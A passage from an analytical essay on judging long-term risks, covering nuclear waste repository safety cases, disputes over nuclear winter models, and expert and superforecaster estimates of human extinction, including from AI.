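Oklo is also subject to a selection effect, because geologists can find only the ancient reactors whose uranium stayed in place. If groundwater had dissolved nine out of ten, the tenth might look just like Oklo. Oklo therefore shows that rock can contain nuclear waste for two billion years, but not how often it does. It is more useful for checking a model of one process, such as how uranium oxide dissolves, than for estimating the chance that a repository will work.

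### Whether anyone can validate the models

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, meaning establish that it is true. Verification is possible in a closed system such as arithmetic, where all the premises are known. A groundwater model is open because geologists measure the rock at a limited number of boreholes and have to guess what lies between them, and because conditions may later change in ways the model leaves out.

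Agreement with observations does not solve this problem because, as with climate models, different models may fit the same data and errors may cancel out. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that successful predictions can only partly confirm a model. They objected to agencies calling models "validated" because the public would think the models were known to be right.

In a 2005 paper, the hydrologist John Bredehoeft estimated from limited data that in 20 to 30 per cent of cases, new information showed that the basic picture behind a groundwater model was mistaken. Germany had a costly surprise of this sort at Asse, an old salt mine. HeadTopics' *Onkalo* recounts how operators put more than 125,000 drums of waste there, trusting the salt to keep water out. Critics warned of the danger in 1979, and by 1988 salty water was leaking in. But Asse was a worked-out mine full of cavities, not a site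 chosen and dug to hold waste.

Defenders of safety cases reply that they need only an upper bound on the dose, not an exact prediction, and that a model can be adequate for that purpose even if many of its details are wrong. The Finnish guide requires analysts to choose methods and data so that the real releases and doses will almost certainly be lower than the calculated ones. In the village well example, the iodine could escape from a single canister 100 times faster than assumed and the dose would still be only a fifth of the limit.

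This is a good answer to doubts about particular numbers but, as with fault trees, a weaker one to the worry that the analysis has left out something important. It can also be hard to tell which assumption is the cautious one. More groundwater makes the clay swell sooner, which protects the canister, but it may also bring more of the sulphide that corrodes copper. Some critics reject such predictions altogether. *Energy Realpolitik* (2008) finds no convincing evidence that anyone can predict a repository's safety over thousands of years, or even hundreds. But it points out that a leak would affect only a limited area and number of people, which bounds how far the harm could spread.

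### Copper in water without oxygen

The safety cases in Finland and Sweden depend heavily on copper. A copper shell five centimetres thick can last a million years only if it loses no more than 0.05 micrometres, or roughly 200 layers of atoms, a year on average. Oxygen left in the tunnels after closure will soon run out, and standard chemistry implies that pure water without oxygen hardly corrodes copper.

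Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion scientist at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, disputed this. In studies from 2007 and 2015 (mentioned in HeadTopics' *Finlandia*, 2026), he and his colleagues argued that such water corrodes copper, releasing hydrogen. If they were right and the reaction continued, it would affect every canister.

Researchers at Uppsala University, funded by SKB, repeated the work with very pure copper and water and found no sign of continuing corrosion. Other sources of hydrogen, such as the steel in the test equipment, could explain the earlier results. SKB also calculated that, if Hultquist were right, the hydrogen would escape through the clay so slowly that it would build up and almost stop the reaction. The copper would then lose only a small part of its thickness in a million years. This calculation is valuable because it does not depend on who is right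 about the chemistry, although it assumes that the clay stays in place.

The dispute still affected licensing. In 2018 a Swedish environmental court advised the government not to approve SKB's repository without more evidence about the canisters, including how they corrode in oxygen-free water. Sweden's radiation safety regulator recommended approval the same day. SKB supplied more evidence, and the government approved the repository in 2022. Most specialists now accept the standard chemistry, but the longest experiments have lasted only decades, and the extrapolation to a million years rests on theory.

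### A badly packed drum in New Mexico

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico holds waste from the American nuclear weapons programme in a salt bed about 650 metres underground. Its long-term safety case covers 10,000 years. On 14 February 2014, just under 15 years after the plant opened, a drum burst and released plutonium and americium. A small amount reached the surface through the ventilation system, and tests found slight contamination in about 20 workers. The plant stopped accepting waste for about three years.

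Workers at Los Alamos had packed the drum with nitrate salts and a wheat-based cat litter to soak up liquid. Nitrates can react with plant material and give off heat, which a mineral litter would have avoided. Because the repository's salt had not failed, the accident is little evidence against the prediction that the salt will contain the waste after closure. But it does count against the assumption that what goes into a repository will match what its designers specified.

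That assumption matters at Onkalo too, because a safety case for perfect canisters would not apply to badly sealed ones. If inspectors missed a hole in one of every 1,000 canisters, about three of the 3,300 would be defective from the start. SKB's scenarios include canisters with such holes, and the Finnish guide requires analysts to consider manufacturing and installation faults. Engineers can test packing directly, unlike corrosion over a million years. Tu.no's *Snart klar* (2026) reports that Posiva rehearsed the whole process at its encapsulation plant from August 2024 to January 2025, and that the rehearsal showed improvements were needed.

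### Future drilling

People might also drill into a repository by accident long after everyone has forgotten about it. Scientists can use theory and experiments to put bounds on how fast copper corrodes, but not to predict how often people will drill in 5,000 years' time, or why. The academy committee that advised on Yucca Mountain concluded in 1995 that there was no scientific way to predict the probability of such an intrusion, even over 10,000 years. It recommended assuming that one happens and calculating how well the repository would still contain the waste.

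For the New Mexico plant, which lies in an oil and gas region, the EPA instead requires analysts to assume that future drilling continues at the average rate of the past 100 years. When the plant applied for certification in 1996, this came to about 47 deep boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years. The rule makes the calculation possible, but the result is sensitive to recent drilling. By 2019 an oil boom had roughly doubled the figure.

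Finland's guide is closer to the academy's approach. Analysts must consider a drill hitting a canister, and assume that the drillers don't know the waste is there. The analysts may assume that this happens no earlier than 200 years after closure. The guide also calls for an estimate of the probability of such a hit, where practicable.

Choosing the right site can make drilling less likely. The guide treats nearby natural resources as a reason to reject a site. Olkiluoto has no known ores worth mining, and its deep groundwater is too salty to drink. These features will deter drilling only if people still want roughly what they want now, and uranium had few uses before the twentieth century. Posiva must also preserve records for the Finnish state, which will take over responsibility after closure. American planners have considered huge warning monuments for the New Mexico site, but a monument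 might attract treasure hunters, as the pyramids did.

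## Nuclear winter

Researchers who study nuclear winter trace the effects of smoke step by step, from burning cities to failed harvests on other continents, much as analysts of nuclear waste trace radioactivity from a leaking canister to a village well. The only direct test would be a nuclear war, so nuclear winter researchers have had to test the steps separately.

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would start enormous forest fires, and that the smoke might block sunlight over much of the Northern Hemisphere. A year later Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan added the darker smoke from burning cities and called the result "nuclear winter". *Climate and Smoke* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1990) restates their original projections that land would cool by 10 to 25°C on average, and the middle of continents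 by 30 to 35°C. Their 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air. *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports that two Soviet scientists also found freezing temperatures in 1983 using a three-dimensional climate model, though a crude one with only two layers of air.

### From warheads to famine

The hypothesis is a chain in which each step depends on the one before:

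1. Weapons used. Governments decide how many warheads to fire, how powerful, and at what.
2. Area burned. The flash can ignite materials kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires in damaged buildings.
3. Soot produced. Some of the burning fuel turns into soot, which absorbs sunlight strongly.
4. Soot reaching the stratosphere. Rain soon removes soot from the lower atmosphere. But sunlight warms soot, which heats the air around it and makes it rise (self-lofting), and some may get above the rain.
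5. Time aloft. In the stratosphere, soot can last for years.
6. Cooling. Less sunlight reaches the ground, so the land cools and rainfall declines.
7. Harvests. Cold, darkness and drought reduce crop yields.
8. Deaths. The number of people who starve depends on food stocks, trade and how well farmers adapt.

For a full-scale war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, Turco and colleagues multiplied the amount of each fuel that would burn by the share that would turn into soot:

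| Fuel | Burned (million tonnes) | Share turning into soot | Soot (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 4,000 | 1% | 40 |
| Oil | 600 | 6% | 36 |
| Plastics | 200 | 8% | 16 |
| Asphalt roofing | 125 | 10% | 12.5 |
| Vegetation | 150 | 0.3% | 0.45 |
| Total | 5,075 | about 2% | 105 |

They assumed that rain would quickly remove 20 per cent of this soot, leaving 84 million tonnes. Spread over the Northern Hemisphere, that is about a third of a gram per square metre. Each gram absorbs as much light as a black sheet of about 7 square metres, so the optical depth (a measure of how much light the smoke absorbs) is 0.33 × 7, or 2.3. About a tenth of the light, e^(−2.3), gets straight down through the smoke.

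In climate models of a July war, average land temperatures between 30 and 70 degrees north fell by about 5°C at a smoke optical depth of 0.3, 13°C at 1 and 22°C at 3. Ten times as much smoke caused only about four times as much cooling, because once smoke blocks most of the sunlight, adding more makes little difference. In winter, when there is less sunlight to block, the cooling was only a few degrees.

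The last two steps are the hardest to calculate. Firstpost reports a crop simulation in which a large war cut the world's maize yields by up to 80 per cent. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, but that figure depends on assumptions about whether countries would keep trading food and how people would adapt. *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's summary of a lecture by Toon, reports that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from none to everyone on Earth.

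### Multiplying the uncertainties

Because the steps multiply, modest uncertainty about each can produce large uncertainty about the result. Four quantities determine how much soot reaches the stratosphere: the area burned, the fuel per square kilometre, the share of fuel that turns into soot and the share of soot that rises high enough. In an invented example, the best estimates multiply to 5 million tonnes, and the true value of each quantity has a 95 per cent chance of lying between half and twice its estimate.

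If the errors are independent, some will probably be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The square-root rule that weapons engineers use for independent uncertainties applies here to the number of doublings. Four steps, each off by one doubling, give a combined error of √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 doublings, or a factor of four. If the errors all go in the same direction, they add up to four doublings, or a factor of 16.

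| Relation between the errors | Combined uncertainty | 95 per cent range (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Factor of 4 | 1.25 to 20 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between any two | Factor of 9 | 0.6 to 45 |
| Perfectly correlated | Factor of 16 | 0.3 to 80 |

Two more steps with the same uncertainty, such as how long the soot stays aloft and how much of the crop is lost, would raise the combined uncertainty to a factor of 5.5 if the errors are independent and 64 if they are perfectly correlated.

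Some of the real errors are probably correlated. A city with little to burn produces less soot, and its weaker fire leaves that soot lower in the atmosphere, where rain can remove it. To allow for the worst case, Turco and colleagues calculated the optical depth with every input at its lowest value and then with every input at its highest. The results ranged from 0.24 to 10.4, a factor of more than 40. Even an optical depth of 0.24 would have cut average sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by about 35 per cent, so the uncertainty did not overturn their conclusion about a full-scale war.

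But that range was based on the assumption that rain would quickly remove no more than 25 per cent of the soot. A year later, a war in the Persian Gulf tested this assumption.

### Kuwait's burning oil wells

In January 1991 Iraqi forces began setting fire to Kuwait's oil wells. Discover (1992) recounts how Sagan went on American television on 22 January and compared the likely effects to those of the Tambora eruption of 1815, which led to a "year without a summer". He warned of crop failures, especially in South Asia. Turco had calculated that although the fires would make less than 1 per cent as much smoke as a full-scale nuclear war, a significant amount might rise almost to the stratosphere. The Middle East might cool by about 3°C. The main fear was that smoke would cool the Tibetan plateau, whose summer warmth draws in the monsoon rains.

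Other scientists disagreed before the outcome was known. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted* reports that the British Meteorological Office and a team at Livermore expected strong local cooling but little effect on global temperatures. Michael MacCracken, who led the Livermore team, compared the worst plausible cloud to the pollution on a bad day at Los Angeles airport.

They were right about the main point. Most of the smoke rose only about 3 kilometres, and some reached 6. Kuwait was at times 11°C colder than normal and Bahrain had its coldest May on record, but the monsoon did not fail. Some wells gave off white smoke, so the smoke as a whole was only about half as dark as expected and absorbed less of the heat that would have made it rise. Its particles also mixed with water instead of repelling it, so rain probably removed them sooner. Firefighters put out the last of about 650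 fires in November 1991, although some early estimates had said it would take three years.

The forecast failed at the fourth step, the rise of soot into the stratosphere, so it did not test the central claim that soot there would cool the Earth. This is only a partial defence, because if almost no soot gets that high, the later steps do not matter. Turco and colleagues had also relied on soot repelling water in their work on nuclear war, though they had mentioned evidence that soot from crude oil might be an exception.

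Burning oil wells are also a poor analogue for burning cities. Each well heated a narrow column of air, whereas fires across a city might merge into a firestorm, a single huge fire that draws in air from all sides and drives smoke much higher. The Kuwait fires gave good reason to distrust confident forecasts of self-lofting, but little evidence about firestorms.

### Smoke from Canadian forests

In August 2017, wildfires in western Canada created storm clouds that carried smoke to a height of about 12 kilometres. Pengfei Yu and colleagues (2019) found that sunlight then lifted the smoke to 23 kilometres within two months, and that satellites could detect it for more than eight months. According to Eos, the team also simulated the smoke with the kind of model that researchers use for nuclear winter, and the simulated plume closely matched the real one.

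This was a success for the idea of self-lofting, which had failed over Kuwait. But it was not entirely a prediction, because Yu and colleagues inferred how much soot the smoke contained, about 2 per cent, from how fast it rose. The speed of the rise therefore cannot also count as an independent check. The smoke also disappeared about 40 per cent sooner than the standard model implied. The team concluded that ozone was breaking down the smoke, and added this reaction to the model.

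The study supports the claim that soot already high in the atmosphere will rise further and remain there for months. It does not show how much soot a burning city would produce, or how much would get high enough for self-lofting to lift it further. The Canadian smoke contained only a few thousand tonnes of soot, about a thousandth of the amount in the best-known scenario for a regional war. Mike Mills, an atmospheric scientist who was not involved in the study, went too far when he told Eos it showed that models predicting devastation from a regional nuclear war "are accurate".

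There is little evidence from real city fires. Alan Robock and colleagues cite the fires in San Francisco in 1906 and Hiroshima in 1945 as cases where smoke reached the stratosphere. In 2018 Robock and Brian Zambri looked for global cooling after American bombers burned dozens of Japanese cities in 1945, but the records were too uncertain to show whether the smoke had any effect.

### A war between India and Pakistan

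In the best-known regional scenario, India and Pakistan each explode 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs over cities. In 2007, researchers at American universities estimated that the fires would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere and cool the world by more than 1°C. The amount of soot there would take seven years to fall to 37 per cent of its starting level. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills et al., 2014) later put this time at 8.7 years and projected a loss of 20 to 50 per cent of the ozone over populated areas.

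Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos reached a very different answer in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). They simulated the fireballs, the spread of the fires and the rise of the smoke instead of assuming that soot would start high up. Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019) puts their soot total at about 4 million tons, close to the university groups' figure. But in the simulation, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove, and the cooling was slight and brief, mainly around the Arctic. Reisner and colleagues pointed out that large forest fires and volcanic eruptions have also had limited long-term effects on the climate.

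Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, traces the disagreement to how much fuel each group assumed, what kind of fire it expected and where it initially placed the soot. The Los Alamos team had modelled a suburb of Atlanta, and Robock, Toon and a colleague objected in 2019 that the centres of Indian and Pakistani cities contain much more fuel.

*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020), a study from Livermore, suggests that each side could be right about the cities it had in mind. The researchers simulated individual smoke plumes and put the resulting soot into a global climate model. ZME Science reports the cooling they found for different kinds of city.

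| Study | What burns | Where the soot goes | Global cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| University groups | Dense cities | Starts high and rises into the stratosphere | More than 1°C, for years |
| Los Alamos | A suburb | Mostly stays low | Slight and brief |
| Livermore, first case | Dense cities | Much of it rises high | 1 to 1.5°C |
| Livermore, second case | Suburbs | Mostly stays low | Little or none |

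Robock and colleagues list the Livermore work among studies that found "very similar results" to their own, but this is true only of the first case. The main disagreement is therefore about fuel and fire, and researchers can investigate both without a war. According to Toon's lecture summary, satellites can now measure the types and volumes of buildings worldwide, which would improve estimates of fuel. Nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings, and no US federal agency has set up a research programme to do so.

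The amount of soot also depends on the choice of scenario. Parthemore (2019), in *The Human and Climatic Effects of an India-Pakistan Nuclear Conflict*, describes a later study by Toon and colleagues, in which a terrorist attack on Indian officials leads to war in 2025. The two countries use up to 250 weapons, many of them more powerful than those in the original scenario, and the fires release 16 to 36 million tonnes of soot. That is several times the original figure, without any change in the assumptions about how smoke rises.

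### The National Academies report

In a defence law for 2021, the US Congress asked for an independent review of the subject, leaving out radioactive fallout. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), sets out four scenarios for future studies:

- 2,000 warheads in a large war between major nuclear powers
- 400 warheads in a moderate one
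- 150 warheads in a war between regional powers
- a single explosion

The committee assumed that countries would fire only about half their weapons. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than today's arsenals contain.

The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate how any of the four scenarios would affect the climate or the food supply. It judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well, but that fires, their emissions, and the effects on ecosystems and society are among the most uncertain links in the causal chain. Past city fires may be poor guides because building materials have changed, and nobody knows whether rubble burns like standing buildings or how well firefighters could work after an attack. The committee also warned that uncertainty accumulates along the chain.

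The committee did not answer whether 150 warheads could cause a famine, and some readers may wrongly take the lack of a figure as reassurance. But a single figure for each scenario would have hidden the dispute over fuel and fire. The committee could still have given conditional estimates, such as the cooling to expect if 5 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere, since researchers largely agree that a large amount of soot there would cool the world substantially.

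The committee instead recommended that several groups run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists do. This would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the inputs. The committee also called for new measurements of fires.

### Weapons laboratories and disarmament

Some observers suspect that scientists' forecasts depend on who employs them. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) argues that researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling since the 1980s, while those at the Livermore and Los Alamos weapons laboratories have disputed it or stressed the uncertainties. If a successful first strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests, the threat to launch one is less believable, which weakens part of the case for the weapons these laboratories design. Ross also complains that the laboratories,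 which have far more money and computing power than the university groups, do not work with them.

The university researchers have political aims as well. Robock and colleagues urge scientists to work to eliminate nuclear weapons, and say they are proud that their research helped to end the arms race. In the 1980s the Livermore physicist Edward Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer". Ross accepts that neither side was politically neutral and that many criticisms of the civilian research are reasonable.

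Several of Livermore's results do not fit the charge that the laboratory was protecting its weapons. In 1983 MacCracken used a climate model similar to the Soviet one and got similar results. Livermore's 2020 study found substantial cooling when dense cities burned. Livermore's forecast for the Kuwait oil fires was also much better than Sagan's. A scientist's employer may be a good reason to check an assumption, but checking it here requires finding out how much fuel there is in cities such as Lahore and Mumbai.

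### New results and the United Nations panel

*Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* (Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues, 2026) simulated a war on the Ukraine-Russia border, again with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs and 5 million tonnes of soot. According to the University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, Russia by around 5°C and the United States by around 4°C. The effects lasted about six years.

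The study adds evidence about what soot would do high in the atmosphere, but it does not settle how much would get there. A supplement to the paper argues that 5 million tonnes is plausible. It starts with 210 to 450 million tonnes of fuel in the region and assumes that 70 per cent is urban, 4 per cent of the urban fuel turns into soot, and 80 per cent of the soot remains after losses near the fires. That gives 4.7 to 10 million tonnes of soot. If 30 to 70 per cent of the fuel lies where the bombs start fires, the range is 1.4 to 7.1 million tonnes.

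This range does not exclude smoke that never rises high enough, which is the main point in dispute between Los Alamos and its critics. The range also depends heavily on the 4 per cent figure. The 1990 estimates for a larger war imply about 2 per cent, which would lower the range to between 0.7 and 3.5 million tonnes, too low to include 5 million. The figure may be higher for modern cities because they contain more plastic, but it is hard to say how much higher without measurements of smoke from burning buildings.

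Another team, Zhihong Zhuo and colleagues, found that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could damage the ozone layer as much as a larger war between the United States and Russia, as Le Page (2026) reports in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*. Zhuo presented the results in May.

The United Nations is reviewing the whole chain for the first time since 1988. In December 2024, the General Assembly created a panel of 21 experts to examine the effects of nuclear war on climate, health, farming and society, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. In an earlier committee vote, 144 countries supported the plan and only France, Russia and the United Kingdom opposed it, according to OHS Career. The French and Russian governments had already argued that such studies offered nothing new or were too inconclusive to affect policy (Ossoff,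 2016).

The panel may also have trouble appearing impartial. The Japan Times reports that at its first meeting, in September 2025, co-deputy chair Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters that members hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". That is one of the claims the panel needs to examine. Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) that the aim was not to be alarmist, and that the report should identify where scientists agree and where they need more research. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the panel's work as still under way in November. The panel's report is due in 2027.

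## Expert forecasts of human extinction

Much of the dispute about nuclear winter concerns fuel and fire, which researchers could measure. Extinction caused by an engineered pandemic or by future AI is harder to break into measurable steps, and it has no past cases to count. Anyone who wants to know its probability therefore has little choice but to ask people for their estimates.

Many people have estimated the probability of human extinction. An informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes produced a median estimate of 19 per cent for extinction by 2100. Toby Ord, who helped devise the formula for argument failure, later put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six.

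Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox (2020) reviewed the methods behind such figures in *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards*. They compared the methods' rigour, treatment of uncertainty, accessibility to researchers with few resources, and usefulness to policymakers. None was best on every count. A single expert's opinion is quick to get and easy to quote, but readers can't inspect the reasoning behind it. A fault tree shows the reasoning, though for extinction most of its numbers would be opinions too. A survey averages out individual errors but keeps any bias that the respondents share. Beard, Rowe and Fox also complained that people who study existential risk often repeat figures from poor applications of a method when better ones exist.

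### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was a much more careful survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, recruited 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers, along with 89 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts about world events up to about two years ahead. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree on good predictions.

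The tournament had 172 questions and four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. Later they joined teams, discussed the questions and wrote a shared document giving the strongest arguments for the team's median forecast and for higher and lower ones. The organisers paid prizes for accuracy and for explanations that persuaded others.

A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. Extinction included the population falling below 5,000. The table gives median forecasts for 2100 from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers.

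| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

These figures look more precise than they are. The superforecasters' median estimates for AI, nuclear war, pandemics and natural disasters add up to 0.47 per cent, less than half of the 1 per cent they gave for extinction from all causes. Medians need not add up, and some forecasters may have had other dangers in mind. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 1 per cent figure was narrow, with an upper end only about twice its lower end, but it reflects how much the median might change with a different sample of superforecasters. It does not measure how far all of them might be from the truth.

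Forecasters disagree even about how the risks rank. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are about 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe in the next century. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause extinction.

The wording of the question may matter even more. When the organisers surveyed college graduates and asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, the estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold. Part of the drop may have come from the examples shown with the question, some of which were very unlikely events. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who had more settled views or more practice with probabilities. Even if the effect on them were a thousand times smaller, their estimates would fall by a factor of 1,000,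 far more than the gap between the two groups.

### Four months without agreement

The superforecasters and the experts hardly changed each other's forecasts. To move from a 0.38 per cent probability of extinction from AI to the experts' 3 per cent, a superforecaster would need, by Bayes' rule, evidence about eight times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it will not. Neither group seems to have found an argument that the other considered that strong.

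Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this is puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as Bayesians should. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future, which fits this explanation but would also fit a sincere belief that the danger is decades away.

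In comments on the announcement, some participants blamed the format, describing hastily written notes, anonymous teammates and waits of more than a week for a reply. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical of their fields. About 42 per cent of the experts and 9 per cent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated extinction as a priority.

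People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. These dangers have little in common technically, so the forecasts probably reflect each person's general outlook as well as evidence about each danger.

### Rewarding people for predicting one another

Scoring a forecast normally requires knowing the outcome. For questions about years after 2030, the organisers instead used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn more the closer they come to predicting other people's forecasts. This lets forecasters learn their scores within days instead of decades.

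Suppose forecasters are split into two teams, and each forecaster's penalty is the square of the gap, in percentage points, between their answer and the other team's median. Dana privately puts the risk of extinction at 3 per cent but expects the other team's median to be 1 per cent. If Dana is right about the other team, answering 3 brings a penalty of 4 points and answering 1 brings none, so Dana does best by giving an answer that Dana does not believe.

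Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, argue that this problem should disappear if the forecasters are skilled and conscientious. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could win by all saying zero without doing any work, or by all saying 100 million after a quick search. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna will do serious modelling, they can match her answer of 500 million only by doing the same work.

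This argument assumes that people who work hard on a question expect others who work as hard to reach the same answer. That may be reasonable for next month's oil price, but it was false for extinction, where two groups of capable people worked for months and still estimated its probability at 1 and 6 per cent.

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using information that few others have. Karger and Monrad's team suggest large groups as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 per cent. If each has a 1 per cent chance, that figure rises to about 60 per cent. A mistake that both teams share is worse, because the scores cannot reveal it. Everyone would get a perfect score by forecasting 1 per cent, even if the right answer were 5 per cent.

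The method has passed one experimental test. The researchers asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, including Covid cases, oil prices and the weather, a little under four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, a second for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third entered a random draw. On the main measure, the first two groups were almost equally accurate and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better. This shows that the method can make people try harder on ordinary questions, where such a panel is likely to be roughly right, but not that the panel would be roughly right about extinction.

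Participants in the tournament gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what each group of participants would forecast. Hadshar reports that those who best predicted others' forecasts were less worried about extinction. The five AI experts with the best scores on these predictions gave a median forecast of 0.24 per cent for extinction from AI, compared with 3 per cent for all the AI experts.

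Five people is a very small sample, and there is a simpler explanation than better judgement. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone with an extreme view will usually misjudge the median, whether or not the view is correct. The participants most worried about AI did overestimate how worried others were. Superforecasters also scored better because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, many of whom they had talked to for years. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' forecasts.

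In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) called such measures a "silver standard" and said they deserved trust only where they proved useful, for example by predicting real outcomes. It will be a long time before forecasts of extinction by 2100 can be checked this way.

### Questions that could move a forecast by 2030

Another substitute for testing long-term forecasts is to find questions that will be answered soon and whose answers should change those forecasts. In an invented example, a forecaster puts the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the probability of a serious warning event by 2030 at 20 per cent. The extinction forecast will rise to 11 per cent if the event happens and fall to 1 per cent if it does not. If the forecaster is consistent, the average of these two figures, weighted by the probability of each outcome,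 must equal the current forecast, and it does: (0.2 × 11) + (0.8 × 1) = 3.

The expected change in the forecast measures how informative the question is. In this example, it is (0.2 × 8) + (0.8 × 2), or 3.2 percentage points. A more dramatic event might raise the forecast to 50 per cent but have only one chance in 1,000 of happening. The expected change is then less than 0.1 points, so a question about that event is barely informative.

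In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find informative questions about AI, and turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. One asks whether, by 2030, AI systems will do something like freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of a country's people for over a year. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their minds. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

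Even so, the best question scored only 6.3 per cent of the maximum possible. That question is about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffective response, and its answer isn't due until 2050. The best question from the websites scored 0.28 per cent.

These scores depend on people's predictions about their own future opinions, which may be wrong. After a warning event, a sceptic might decide that it was not so serious, just as defenders of Newton's laws could have blamed the atmosphere if astronomers had not found Neptune. The method also does not help with a catastrophe that comes without warning. People with opposite long-term views may also agree about the near future. In the tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-term questions.

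The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The worried group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. Once the questions are settled, it will be possible to check whether the participants revise their forecasts as they said they would.

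### The record of long-range forecasts

Few long-range forecasts can be scored, and almost none of those concern anything as rare as extinction. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. They chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts over decades, but only on some subjects, and extinction may not be one of them.

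Technology forecasts have a mixed record. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a panel judged fewer than half of them correct and on time. For computers and communications, the figure was about 80 per cent. But because Kahn and Wiener were predicting innovations they thought likely, their record provides little evidence of whether someone can tell a 0.4 per cent risk from a 3 per cent one.

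By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6 per cent. Across four AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent.

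Both groups overestimated progress in clean energy technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts in each field expected faster change than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

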